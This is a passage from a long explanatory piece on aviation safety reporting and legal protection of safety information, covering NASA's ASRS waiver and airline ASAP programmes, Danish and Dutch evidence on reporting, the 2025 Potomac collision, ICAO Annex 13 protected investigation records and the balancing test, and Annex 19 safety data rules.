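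A report excluded from ASAP can expose its author in a way that a report to NASA cannot. In a Big Five case, the FAA and the company may use the whole report as evidence, and the FAA may refer it to the police. In other excluded cases, the FAA may not use the report as evidence, but its committee member passes on the date, flight number and apparent violation so that the agency can investigate. If an airline captain broke a rule on purpose and confessed through ASAP, the FAA would know which flight to investigate, whereas a confession made only to NASA would give it no lead.

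| | ASRS with the sanction waiver | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA | The company, then the joint committee |
| Who decides on leniency | The FAA, subject to appeal | The committee, or its FAA member if there is no consensus |
| Deadline | Ten days from the event or from when the person should have known of it | At the committee's discretion; none if the report is the only evidence |
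| Earlier violations | A finding in the past five years rules out the waiver | The committee may exclude a repeat of a problem it has already addressed |
| If the person qualifies | No fine or suspension, but possibly a finding of violation | No FAA action, but possibly retraining |
| If the person does not qualify | The FAA may impose a penalty but may not use the report, except for accidents and crimes | The FAA may investigate the event, and may use the whole report in Big Five cases |

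ASAP is more generous to an honest employee who files late or has made an unrelated mistake before. It can also correct a problem directly, because the people who run the operation sit on the committee and know who reported. But it requires much more trust, because the employee confesses to both the employer and the regulator in the hope that the committee will accept the report. Any party can also leave an ASAP agreement at any time and for any reason. AOPA has described a standoff over airline programmes that disappointed both the FAA's acting administrator and the NTSB.

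If the committee rejects an airline pilot's ASAP report, the pilot may still need the waiver, which requires proof that a report also reached NASA in time.

### What neither scheme stops

The regulation on ASRS reports binds only the head of the FAA. An employer that learns of an error from its own flight data or a passenger's complaint can discipline the pilot even if the FAA has waived the penalty. ASAP restricts the employer more. Outside the Big Five, the company may not use the report to start or support disciplinary proceedings, but it may still act on information it obtained independently. European law also protects reporters against their employers, as a later section explains.

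Foreign regulators make no promise under either scheme. If an American crew breaks a rule in another country's airspace, that country can still impose its own penalty despite an FAA waiver. Prosecutors can also act, and both schemes exclude crimes.

Neither scheme protects anyone from a civil suit, but they leave different evidence behind. NASA keeps neither the reporter's name nor the original report. A company in ASAP should keep its safety records for at least two years, and its programme manager tracks whether the same person is involved in repeated violations. Federal law can prevent the FAA from releasing ASAP material to the public, though a rejected report loses this protection. A later section covers whether a court can order an airline to hand over its files.

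### "Get out of jail free"

The waiver Bond attacked is gone, but critics still object, as he did, that a pilot can break a rule, fill in a form and avoid the consequences. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a practical guide for its members, acknowledges that pilots often report to obtain the current waiver.

The aviation lawyer Reigel writes in *Changes To The Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities For Mechanics* that the programme's conditions keep it from being a blanket "get-out-of-jail-free card". Since 1979 the waiver has not covered deliberate violations, and someone who breaks a rule through carelessness can rarely use it twice within five years. Ferguson lost his licence for 60 days despite a clean record.

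The conditions limit abuse, and the justification for waiving the penalty even when the FAA can already prove a violation is that the waiver encourages pilots to share information only they have. A pilot who reports only to protect a licence can still describe a cluttered map display, and NASA can still warn others about it. The designers of ASRS expected some self-serving reports and, according to Winant, decided that the benefits justified accepting them. The next section examines how much the waiver increases reporting.

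The waiver is still somewhat unfair, because two equally careless pilots may be treated differently if only one of them knew about the form. The difference matters less now that the FAA has moved towards leniency for everyone. Under a policy introduced in 2015, it aims to bring people back into compliance by the most effective means and reserves legal action mainly for those who are unwilling to comply or repeatedly fail to. The FAA's *Compliance Program* cites ASRS and ASAP among the efforts that demonstrated the benefits of a "non-blaming" approach. Bond had argued that the same kind of leniency would undermine the FAA's ability to enforce its rules.

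## Does protection bring more reports, and do reports make flying safer?

The defence of the waiver depends on two claims: that people report more when they have less to fear, and that their reports make flying safer. Either could be true without the other. The best evidence on the first claim comes from Denmark and the Netherlands. In 2001 Denmark gave legal protection to people who reported. At about the same time, Dutch prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court over a near miss.

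### Denmark's law of 2001

In the 1990s Danish pilots sent reports of safety problems to the Civil Aviation Administration, which had no legal means of keeping them from the press. In 1997 the freedom of information act forced it to reveal the contents of reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the administration additional information. Christensen (2007) recorded in *Learning from Incidents* that, as a result, the administration received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

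Controllers were also withholding reports. In 2000 the chairman of their association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group from airlines, unions and regulators. A parliamentary committee took up the matter, and in 2001 parliament voted unanimously to change the law.

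In Denmark, pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report certain types of event, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Those who fail to report can be fined, and breaching a reporter's confidentiality is also an offence. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller stays immune by reporting it too.

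Reported losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, roughly tripled at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 under new reporting rules. Total reports rose from 15 to 980 in the first year, but the two totals cover different kinds of events. Hudson explains in *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, that controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, while the new rules also covered departures from clearances, equipment failures and much else.

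The increase was smaller among pilots. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference, puts it at more than 75 per cent. Part of the rise may have been a recovery from the 1998 slump. If pilots were still filing at half the 1996 rate when the law took effect, a 75 per cent rise would have left them slightly below the 1996 rate.

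Reporting became compulsory at the same time as immunity was introduced. Naviair also wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic forms, set up a new investigation department and began telling reporters what it had learned from them. Any of these changes could have raised the number of reports. The events of 1997 help to separate the causes, because reports fell by half after a breach of confidentiality, although the duty to report had not changed. The speed of the response in 2001 also suggests that controllers had been holding back, since Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours, before its feedback could have encouraged anyone to report. The increase lasted, with the administration receiving 3,617 reports from all groups in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

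### The Schiphol prosecution

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and abandoned the take-off. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers in 2000. A court fined two and acquitted the third. On appeal, the judges found all three guilty but imposed no sentence.

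Reports from controllers then fell. The *Safety Evolution Guide* from CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers, gives the number of reported occurrences that Dutch controllers had themselves caused. It fell from 45 in 2000 to 36 in 2001 and 26 in 2002, a drop of 42 per cent over the two years. It was 27 in 2003 and returned to 45 in 2004. Moxon reported in Flight International that Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, put the fall at 50 per cent.

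These figures start in the year of the prosecution, so there is no earlier level to compare them with, and they are small enough that chance could change them noticeably. Legal protection also does not easily explain the recovery, because Dutch reporters did not have it until 2006. Before then, the Dutch provider, LVNL, and the airline KLM were lobbying prosecutors and members of parliament, which may have reassured controllers. But the count also depends on how many mistakes controllers made. Schiphol opened a fifth runway in 2003, and Hudson notes that it created a bottleneck on the ground that its designers had not foreseen.

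Other evidence also suggests that fear caused the fall. Erik Merckx of Eurocontrol told Flight International in 2004 that reporting had not dropped in the same way across Europe, so a Europe-wide change in traffic or procedures is an unlikely cause. According to the CANSO guide, controllers also reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigators. If so, more information was lost than the drop in the number of reports suggests.

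In *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009) linked tougher prosecution to less willingness to report, though only in some fields. The study drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, mostly with people in Dutch aviation and the justice system. Houtman had worked for the aviation police for about 20 years before moving to air traffic control. The study also found that pilots and controllers tended to speak freely to the police at first, without a lawyer, but stopped talking openly once they faced prosecution.

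LVNL (2024) described the fall in Dutch reports as one of the few documented cases of its kind. The evidence that protection brings more reports therefore comes largely from two small countries, and from organizations that wanted legal protection or had introduced it, but it is consistent. Reports fell by about half after the Danish disclosures and by nearly as much after the Dutch prosecution, and they rose substantially when Denmark introduced protection. It is uncertain how much of that rise came from immunity and how much from the new duty to report.

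### Why the growth of ASRS proves little

The narrowing of the American waiver in July 1979 could have provided another test, but NASA's chart of monthly reports starts only in January 1981. Rougher figures suggest no lasting collapse in reporting. ASRS received about 490 reports a month in its first quarter and averaged roughly 400 a month in its early days. In 1983, Finlayson and Ims put the figure at 100 a week, or about 430 a month.

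Even exact figures would be hard to interpret, because the FAA could have increased the number of reports by reducing the protection. Once a report protected only the person who filed it, each crew member had a reason to file separately.

By 2023 NASA was receiving 8,841 reports a month, about 20 times the early figure. Immunity may not explain this growth, because the terms of the waiver have changed little since 1985. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997) found that the annual total had already risen from about 3,000 to 32,000. Since then, NASA has put the form online and the airline programmes have become its main source of reports, so a pilot may now add to the ASRS total by filling in a company form, without thinking about NASA.

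A new reporting channel can make a large difference. Controllers' share of ASRS reports jumped from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent in 2010 and 2011, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The FAA had recently started a confidential programme that passed controllers' reports on to NASA. The number of flights matters too. Under the same immunity rules, ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 but only 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

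### Reports are not a measure of events

Suppose two airports have a problem with runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Pilots at the first airport rarely report them. The second airport has an active safety office that encourages people to report them.

| | First airport | Second airport |
|---|---|---|
| Incursions in a year | 200 | 50 |
| Share reported | 10% | 60% |
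| Reports received | 20 | 30 |

Anyone who looked only at the reports would conclude that the second airport was more dangerous, although it had a quarter as many incursions. Trends in reports can mislead in the same way. If the first airport cut its incursions to 150 the next year and persuaded pilots to report 20 per cent of them, it would produce 30 reports. Reports would rise by half even though incursions had fallen by a quarter.

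An analyst could correct for this if they knew what share of events people report, but voluntary reports do not contain that information. Paul Wilson, a Eurocontrol official, told FlightGlobal he believed that for every incident a controller reported, probably more than ten went unreported.

A larger sample would not solve the problem, because people do not choose at random what to report. The waiver gives pilots the strongest reason to file when they think the FAA may have noticed a violation, so ASRS probably receives a larger share of the errors that show up on radar than of other errors. People may also leave out problems they think nobody will fix. Hudson cites a 1990 study of a petrochemical company in which equipment and design featured more in near-miss reports than in the company's accidents, while organization and conflicting goals featured less. ASRS analysts then choose which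 of the reports they receive to put in the public database.

NASA accepts in FAA's *ASRS*, a paper it wrote for the system's first 25 years, that voluntary reports are not "a representative sample" of events, although people sometimes treat them as one. The reports are better at showing that a hazard exists and how it arises. Thirty reliable accounts of pilots missing the same sign are a good reason to inspect the sign, even if nobody knows how many other pilots missed it.

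### From reports to corrections

Some corrections are easy to trace to a report. In 2023 NASA told the FAA that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the oval holding pattern that aircraft fly while they wait at the Gipper radio beacon. A crew could have turned one way while the controller expected the other. The FAA's chart office confirmed the error, notified the control centre in Chicago and said it should have the charts corrected by 5 October.

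The repainted taxiway marking at Los Angeles and the change of procedure at Las Vegas, described in earlier sections, also followed warnings from NASA. The statistical limits of ASRS hardly matter in such cases. A single report can be enough, because someone can check it by comparing the two charts or looking at the paint. Many alerts concern things similarly easy to check. A quarter of the 1,556 alerts NASA issued from 2014 to 2023 were about the condition or maintenance of airport facilities.

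It is harder to show that a correction made flying safer. Early reports under the Danish law revealed many cases that could have led to runway incursions, and in autumn 2002 the administration began a campaign to prevent them. It later found that the problem was mainly among leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Private pilots accounted for 23 incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

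Christensen saw this as gradual improvement, and he may well have been right. But the administration was using reports both to find the problem and to measure its progress. When the figure doubled just after the campaign began, it was probably because pilots had become better at recognizing and reporting incursions rather than because they were causing more of them. The later fall could likewise be at least partly due to pilots reporting less. To find out, the administration would have needed a separate count, for example from radar or airport observers.

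It is much harder to credit reporting with the long fall in fatal airline accidents. Accident rates for jet airliners fell most steeply in the 1960s, before ASRS existed. Other safety measures arrived at about the same time as ASRS or later. After TWA Flight 514 hit the mountain, the FAA also required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Since then, airlines have adopted collision-avoidance equipment and better simulators, and have trained crews to challenge a captain's mistakes. Reports may have helped shape some of these measures, but accident statistics cannot isolate that contribution. NASA's paper calls the prevention of accidents and deaths the "ultimate achievement" of a reporting system, but gives no estimate of how many ASRS has prevented.

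### The collision near Washington

Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, doubted that a shortage of reports was the critical problem. In a 1998 paper on medical safety, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, he argued that there were already many signals of failure and that people needed to agree on which were strong enough to act on. A collision near Washington in January 2025 happened after an agency failed to act on evidence it already had.

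At 8.48 p.m. on 29 January, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile southeast of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. PSA Airlines was operating the jet as American Airlines Flight 5342. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died. It was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

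The FAA had placed a helicopter corridor, Route 4, close to the approach path to the airport's Runway 33. In March 2025, early in its investigation, the NTSB reported that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those encounters, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

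These figures come from the recorded positions of aircraft, so unlike ASRS counts, they do not depend on anyone's decision to report. The NTSB could also compare them with the total number of airline flights at the airport over the same period, which was 944,179. People had been reporting the problem too. The NTSB found from voluntary reports and FAA data that at least once a month between 2011 and 2024, a helicopter set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which instructed the pilots to climb or descend.

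The FAA therefore had ample evidence that the route was dangerous. In its final report, the NTSB included the agency's neglect of that evidence in the probable cause. Skores, reporting for CNN, quotes the NTSB's finding that the FAA had failed to regularly review its helicopter routes and the "available data". The NTSB also blamed the FAA for failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the agency had received repeated warnings. Stronger protection for reporters would probably have made little difference here, because the information had already reached the agency responsible for the route. In 1974, by contrast, the United crew's report had not reached the pilots who needed it.

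One possible reason for the inaction is that every earlier encounter had ended safely. Aerossurance cites research that found airlines learn mainly from incidents that remind them of a past accident. When a risk has repeatedly done no harm, people may come to regard it as normal. Robin Dillon-Merrill, one of the researchers, said the incidents that needed the most attention were "the ones that don't scare you". Thirteen close encounters a day could easily have come to look like ordinary traffic to the FAA, though the research was not about the agency.

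The NTSB made 75 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. It called for changes to the airspace, better collision-avoidance technology and stronger oversight of safety management. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) also mentions reforms to helicopter route design and air traffic control procedures. But the NTSB, like ASRS, cannot compel the FAA to act. In a July 2026 public statement about the recommendations that were still open, the NTSB's chairwoman insisted that all 50 were necessary to prevent another such accident (Homendy, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

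By September the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). One dispute was over whether to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft. The following month, *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision* (Ryan, 2026) described an Army investigation that found gaps in the oversight of military aviation safety. In November 2026, almost two years after the collision, the National Academies warned of continuing safety risks at the airport and called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

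## Which accident investigation records does Annex 13 keep closed?

ASRS does not cover accidents, which go to investigators. Under ICAO's Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and states must keep investigations separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings that do. When investigators name a cause, they mean something that led to the accident, without implying that anyone was at fault.

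Paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 lists the most sensitive records in investigators' files, which prosecutors, regulators and others may also want. The state leading the investigation may not release them for purposes other than accident investigation unless an authority it has designated decides that the benefit of release outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains how to make this decision, called the balancing test.

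### Who takes part

Under the Chicago Convention, the state where an accident happens must open an inquiry. It normally leads the investigation through an authority independent of its aviation regulator, but it can delegate all or part of the work to another state or a regional body. The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, with advisers. For example, if an Irish-registered aircraft designed and assembled by a Brazilian company and flown by a Portuguese airline crashes in Kenya, Kenya leads, and Ireland, Brazil and Portugal may all take part. If Kenya neither investigated nor delegated, any of the three could ask it in writing to hand over the inquiry. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, a state that gets no reply within 30 days should investigate the accident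 itself.

Accredited representatives work under the control of the lead state's investigator-in-charge, but they see nearly everything. They can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the readout of the flight recorders, and receive copies of all relevant documents. In return, they must hand over any relevant information they have. A state whose citizens died or were seriously injured has fewer rights. It may send an expert to visit the scene and follow the investigation, but the expert is entitled only to facts that the lead state has approved for public release.

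### The protected records

Paragraph 5.12 covers the following records:

| Record | Why ICAO considers it sensitive | Where else a requester might look |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice and image recordings, and transcripts of them | They capture people at work, and crews may speak less freely if they distrust the protection | The final report, which may quote a transcript |
| Statements that investigators take from witnesses | Witnesses may have spoken because they expected confidentiality | Another body that has interviewed the same people |
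| Communications between people involved in operating the aircraft | People may communicate less if their words can be used against them | Whoever sent, received or recorded them |
| Medical or private information | People may avoid seeking care if they fear disclosure | The person's doctor |
| Air traffic control recordings and transcripts | They may include conversations inside the control room | The air traffic control provider |
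| Analysis and opinions of investigators and accredited representatives | People may not cooperate if courts use these to assign blame | Experts who run their own tests |
| Draft final reports | They can mislead, because consultation may change them | The sources of the underlying evidence |

Cockpit recordings have the strictest protection, which applies from the moment of the accident, whoever has the recording. The other records are protected only while the investigation authority has custody or control of them, which includes a record it has lent to an outside expert. Paragraph 5.12 therefore does not stop a prosecutor from asking the air traffic control provider for its recording. ICAO intended this, because it regards other inquiries as legitimate and does not want safety investigators to become a convenient source of evidence for them or to obstruct their access to it. It recommends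 that investigators keep only copies and leave the originals where they found them.

Cockpit recordings get special treatment partly because of how they were introduced. When the FAA proposed in the 1960s to make airlines install voice recorders, commenters insisted that only investigators should use the recordings. The FAA agreed not to use them to fine anyone or take action against a licence, but pointed out that it could not bind the courts.

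Many useful records are not on the list. The most important are the measurements from the flight data recorder, such as speed, height and the positions of the controls. The list does protect an investigator's opinion of what those measurements mean. It also leaves out maintenance records, weather reports, fuel samples, laboratory tests, and the crew's training and duty records. ICAO considers manufacturers' trade secrets and information exchanged between states sensitive, but did not list either. It encourages states to decide for themselves whether to protect further records.

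### What the final report may reveal

Investigators may put protected material in the final report if it is pertinent to their analysis, and must leave out the rest. For example, they could quote the crew's discussion of a warning light and omit a conversation about the captain's divorce. Paragraph 5.12.5 requires states to keep the actual cockpit audio and images from the public, which they can do by law, by court order, or by encrypting or overwriting a recording before returning the recorder to its owner.

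The lead state should publish the final report within twelve months if it can. Paragraph 5.12 does not protect the published report, so a lawyer may try to use it as evidence of fault. ICAO objects to this use because investigators sometimes rely on hypotheses, and because they look for as many contributing factors as possible, since each may suggest a way to prevent another accident. Such a factor may not be a cause of the accident in law.

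Annex 13 recommends that states consider holding a separate inquiry into blame, letting courts use only the facts in a report, or barring the report from proceedings about blame altogether. The United States bars any part of an NTSB report from civil suits for damages over the accident. Annex 13 also recommends that states consider exempting investigators from giving courts their opinions on blame.

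### The balancing test

The rules for the test are in Appendix 2 of Annex 13. ICAO's manual turns them into a procedure:

1. Identify the public interest behind the request, such as a fair trial, open government or the regulation of safety. Public curiosity is generally not enough.
2. Check that the record is on the list and, unless it comes from the cockpit recorders, that the investigation authority has custody or control of it.
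3. Send the requester to the original source, if it still has the information.
4. If the request is for criminal, civil, administrative or disciplinary proceedings, find out whether they turn on a "material fact in question" that nobody can establish without the record. This means an essential fact that one side asserts and the other disputes. If other evidence can settle it, the record stays closed.
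5. Weigh the case for release against the likely harm to this and future investigations.
6. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

Choi and Truxal (2024), in *Accessibility of investigation records from the aircraft accident at Bijlmermeer*, a study for a Dutch advisory body, divide the procedure into ten steps. They conclude that the test can never apply to cockpit recordings or their transcripts, because the public may not have them. ICAO's manual applies the test to both, which fits the wording of paragraph 5.12 better. The exception in that paragraph covers every record on the list, and the absolute ban covers only the release of audio and images to the public. A court can therefore listen to a recording in closed session.

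Appendix 2 lists nine factors for the authority to weigh when deciding whether to release a record. They include the purpose of the record, what the requester wants to do with it, whom its release would hurt and whether those people have consented. The authority should also consider how sensitive the record is, whether removing names or summarizing it would help, and whether safeguards can prevent it from spreading further. An urgent threat to health or life favours release. Signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent may also favour it, but they are not decisive. The authority may consider other factors, and Appendix 2 does not assign weights.

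The harm release would do to investigations is hard to estimate. ICAO tells the authority to ask whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that safety information will become unavailable, and suggests looking at precedents and at what people in the industry say. One precedent is the fall in Dutch controllers' reports after the Schiphol prosecution. The benefit of release is usually easier to see, because a defendant or a bereaved family is waiting for an answer. ICAO accepts that in a serious case, when the record bears on an essential disputed fact, the authority might need a strong argument to withhold it. The presumption is against release, but it may carry little weight in a trial over many deaths.

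Requests from the aviation regulator can be even harder to decide, because safety is then a reason both to release the record and to withhold it. The regulator may need a witness statement to ground a dangerous airline at once, but the next witness may say less after seeing a statement used that way.

Each state designates one or more competent authorities to decide whether a record can be disclosed. A court might decide requests for evidence, and an administrative body might decide freedom-of-information requests. The investigation authority could decide requests from the regulator, provided it is independent of the regulator. A legislature can also apply the test in advance to a category of records. Some laws, for instance, make cockpit recordings inadmissible in most criminal proceedings against the crew. Pilots then know when a recording can be used against them, but a judge cannot make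 an exception for an unusual case.

ICAO recommends, but does not require, that the authority record its reasons and refer to them in later cases, so that witnesses can predict what may happen to their statements. The manual advises drafting the reasons before the decision is final, because reasons written afterwards are too easily made to fit the result. States may also send their decisions to ICAO for a public database.

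The authority can limit a release by providing a summary, holding a closed hearing or issuing a protective order, which restricts what recipients may do with the record. Under the U.S. Code, a party to a court case can obtain a cockpit recording only if a judge reviews it in private and finds that the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. The judge must then limit its use to that case and forbid sharing it with anyone who does not need it for the case. If the recording becomes evidence, it must stay under seal.

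### A prosecutor's request, decided twice

The following case is invented. An airliner lands too fast on a wet runway and runs off the end, killing nine passengers and the first officer. A prosecutor charges the captain with manslaughter and asks for the cockpit voice recording. The state has designated a judge as the competent authority for criminal cases.

A prosecutor alleges that the first officer twice told the captain to abandon the landing, which the captain denies. The judge confirms that the cockpit recording is protected and identifies the administration of justice as the competing public interest. The allegation is material because the charge depends on whether the captain ignored a warning. No other evidence can settle it, since the first officer is dead, the control tower recorded only the radio, and the flight data do not show what anyone said. The judge therefore releases the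 recording.

The judge then weighs the two interests. Other pilots may be angry to hear a colleague's words used in a prosecution, and the captain has not consented. But ten people died, the recording may be evidence of gross negligence, and it could equally clear the captain. The judge releases the last two minutes to the prosecution and the defence, orders them not to copy or publish the recording, and hears it in a closed session. The judge explains in writing that no other evidence could settle the point and that the rest of the flight was irrelevant.

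**Refusal.** Now suppose that the first officer survived and testifies to giving both warnings, and that the captain admits hearing them. They disagree only about the aircraft's speed. The prosecutor still wants the recording, hoping the captain's tone of voice will sound reckless to a jury.

The recording has the same protection as before, but the speed can be established from the flight data recorder's measurements, which paragraph 5.12 does not cover. No essential disputed fact depends on the recording, so the judge can refuse the request without weighing the benefit of disclosure against its harm. Even if the prosecutor persuaded the judge that the captain's attitude was a material fact, the request would probably fail. The captain's tone of voice would add little to what the captain had admitted, and crews everywhere would learn that a court might search their conversations for signs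 of a bad attitude. The judge would record that reason, and later prosecutors could read it.

Each state applies the test through its own law, so a judge in another state might reach the opposite result on the same facts. ICAO acknowledges that once an investigation is under way, the needs of the judicial system usually take precedence over investigators' needs. In almost every state, police or judicial authorities take control of the inquiry if there is reason to suspect a crime.

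### The consent rule

Paragraph 5.12 binds the state that leads the investigation, but the other participants face a broader restriction. Accredited representatives and their advisers may not reveal anything about the investigation's progress or findings without the lead state's express consent. Their governments may not release the draft report, or any document they obtained during the investigation, unless the lead state has agreed or has already published it. In the example of the crash in Kenya, Kenya could publish the flight recorder's measurements at any time because they are not on the list, but Brazil would need Kenya's permission.

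The lead state sends the draft report to the participating states, which have 30 days to comment and can ask for up to 60. If the lead state rejects their comments, it should append them to the final report. The consent rule keeps arguments about the draft out of the press and makes the lead state more willing to share evidence, but it also lets that state stop the others from speaking publicly.

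According to IFALPA's summary, the lead state must issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident until the final report is ready. If it releases neither the statement nor the report promptly, a participating state can ask for its written consent to publish a statement about the safety issues. If the lead state consents or doesn't answer within 30 days, the participating state should publish the statement after coordinating with the other participants. This remedy doesn't help if the lead state refuses.

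National disclosure laws can also conflict with the consent rule. A government may receive a document in confidence and then find that its own freedom-of-information law requires the document to be published. Annex 13 recommends that states agree on the limits before they exchange anything. ICAO adds that a state unable to protect a record may prefer not to take possession of it.

After an American Airlines aircraft crashed in Colombia in December 1995, Colombia led the investigation and gave the NTSB complete access to the evidence. But anything in the NTSB's possession could be requested under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments of 1996* (1996), the NTSB therefore avoided bringing any information about the accident into its buildings, which hampered its work.

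Congress changed the law that year. The rule is now in 49 U.S.C. 1114(f), a provision of the U.S. Code. It forbids the NTSB, and any agency that receives information from it, to disclose records or information about the NTSB's part in a foreign aircraft accident investigation. There are two exceptions:

- The NTSB must release the records when the lead state issues its final report or two years after the accident, "whichever occurs first".
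- It may release them earlier if the lead state authorizes it.

The NTSB may also refer to the information at any time in its safety recommendations. Congress amended other parts of the U.S. Code section *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* in 2018 and 2024 but did not change this limit.

The American rule is weaker than the consent rule in that it expires after two years. American law then requires the NTSB to release its records even if the lead state has published nothing and still objects. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on flight data from the China Eastern crash of March 2022, which the NTSB had released in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. A later section returns to that case. Foreign investigators who work with the NTSB can expect about two years of confidentiality, which may be too short for a difficult investigation.

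### How the rule changed

Paragraph 5.12 is older than the detailed test. The version in ICAO's *Amendment No. 11 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2006) already covered witness statements, operational communications, private information, cockpit voice recordings, air traffic control recordings and opinions expressed in analysis. It left "the appropriate authority for the administration of justice" to decide whether to release them, but set out no procedure for doing so.

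The same amendment added legal guidance for states that wanted to protect safety information. Flight Safety Foundation had been asking ICAO since January 2003 to address the threat of unwarranted criminal proceedings during investigations, according to its *FSF Applauds ICAO Amendment to Annex 13* (2006). But the guidance was not binding and allowed an exception wherever there was evidence of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In today's Appendix 2, such evidence is only one of nine factors.

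Investigators still had trouble protecting their records. ICAO set up a task force after meetings in 2008 and 2010, and in 2014 a group of experts began finalizing some of the task force's recommendations. The present framework, which the ICAO Council adopted on 22 February 2016, replaced the earlier text that November.

The 2016 text is stricter than the 2006 text in several ways. It covers the use of records as well as their disclosure, lists cockpit images and draft reports among the protected records, and bans the release of cockpit audio to the public. It also lets states designate bodies other than courts to decide on requests. But it protects records other than cockpit recordings only if they are in the investigation authority's custody or control, a limit the 2006 text did not state.

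In March 2026 the ICAO Council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 in response to concerns that some investigations of suspected attacks on aircraft had not been independent or complete. According to ICAO's announcement, new guidance on conflicts of interest suggests that a state could delegate an investigation or invite outside observers. The amendment also clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. It applies from 23 November 2028. ICAO announced no change to the list of protected records or to the balancing test.

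## What does Annex 19 protect, and when does protection end?

Annex 19 covers the safety data that airlines, air traffic control providers and states collect without waiting for an accident or incident, mainly through voluntary and mandatory reports and the monitoring of normal operations. Annex 13 protects the records that investigators compile after an accident or incident. ICAO adopted Annex 19 in February 2013, bringing together rules on safety management from six other Annexes. Its provisions on protecting data were at first only guidance, but in March 2016 the ICAO Council turned them into standards and recommended practices, which form Appendix 3 and have applied since November 2019.

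Under Annex 19, states must require airlines, air traffic control providers, certified airports, manufacturers and others to run a safety management system. Each organisation uses its system to look for hazards, assess the risks and check whether its precautions work. Its safety policy must state which behaviour is unacceptable and when it will not take disciplinary action. The system depends on employees not hiding their mistakes, so Chapter 5 and Appendix 3 limit how states and organisations may use what they learn.

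### Data, information and sources

Safety data are facts or values, collected from aviation sources, that could be used to maintain or improve safety. They become safety information once somebody has processed, organized or analysed them to help manage safety. A source is the person or organization that supplied them.

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) advises regulators, companies and courts on applying these rules. In one example from the manual's advance version, an air traffic controller reports having briefly lost consciousness at work. No aircraft came too close to another, and the report is the only evidence that anything happened.

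The facts in the report, such as when the controller blacked out, are safety data. If an analyst compares them with duty rosters and other reports and finds that controllers often feel faint towards the end of one night shift, that finding is safety information. The controller is the source of the report, and the controller's employer becomes a source too if it passes the finding to the regulator.

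Removing the controller's name would help protect the controller, but a lawyer could still use the finding about night shifts against the employer. Annex 19 therefore protects organizations as well as people.

### What the rules forbid

Under Appendix 3, states must ensure that nobody uses protected material in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees, operational personnel or organizations. They must also ensure that nobody discloses it to the public or uses it for any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety. A competent authority can allow an exception.

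States must write these protections into national laws, regulations and policies. They must also set up a formal procedure for granting protection and appoint a custodian to apply it to their safety database. A state with a freedom-of-information law must exempt voluntarily supplied safety data and safety information from it. ICAO suggests the simpler precaution of leaving the material with the company, because these laws generally cover only what the government holds. That doesn't help if the company has to send its reports to the government, or if the air traffic control provider is a government agency. If protected material leaks to the press, the state should still refuse to release more of it.

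Despite these prohibitions, States may always use safety data and safety information for preventive, corrective or remedial action, without needing an exception. For example, the employer could stop the controller from working while doctors investigate. ICAO advises that the controller should suffer no loss of money or reputation, even if the doctors recommend retirement. If the employer dismissed the controller instead, other controllers would be unlikely to report anything similar.

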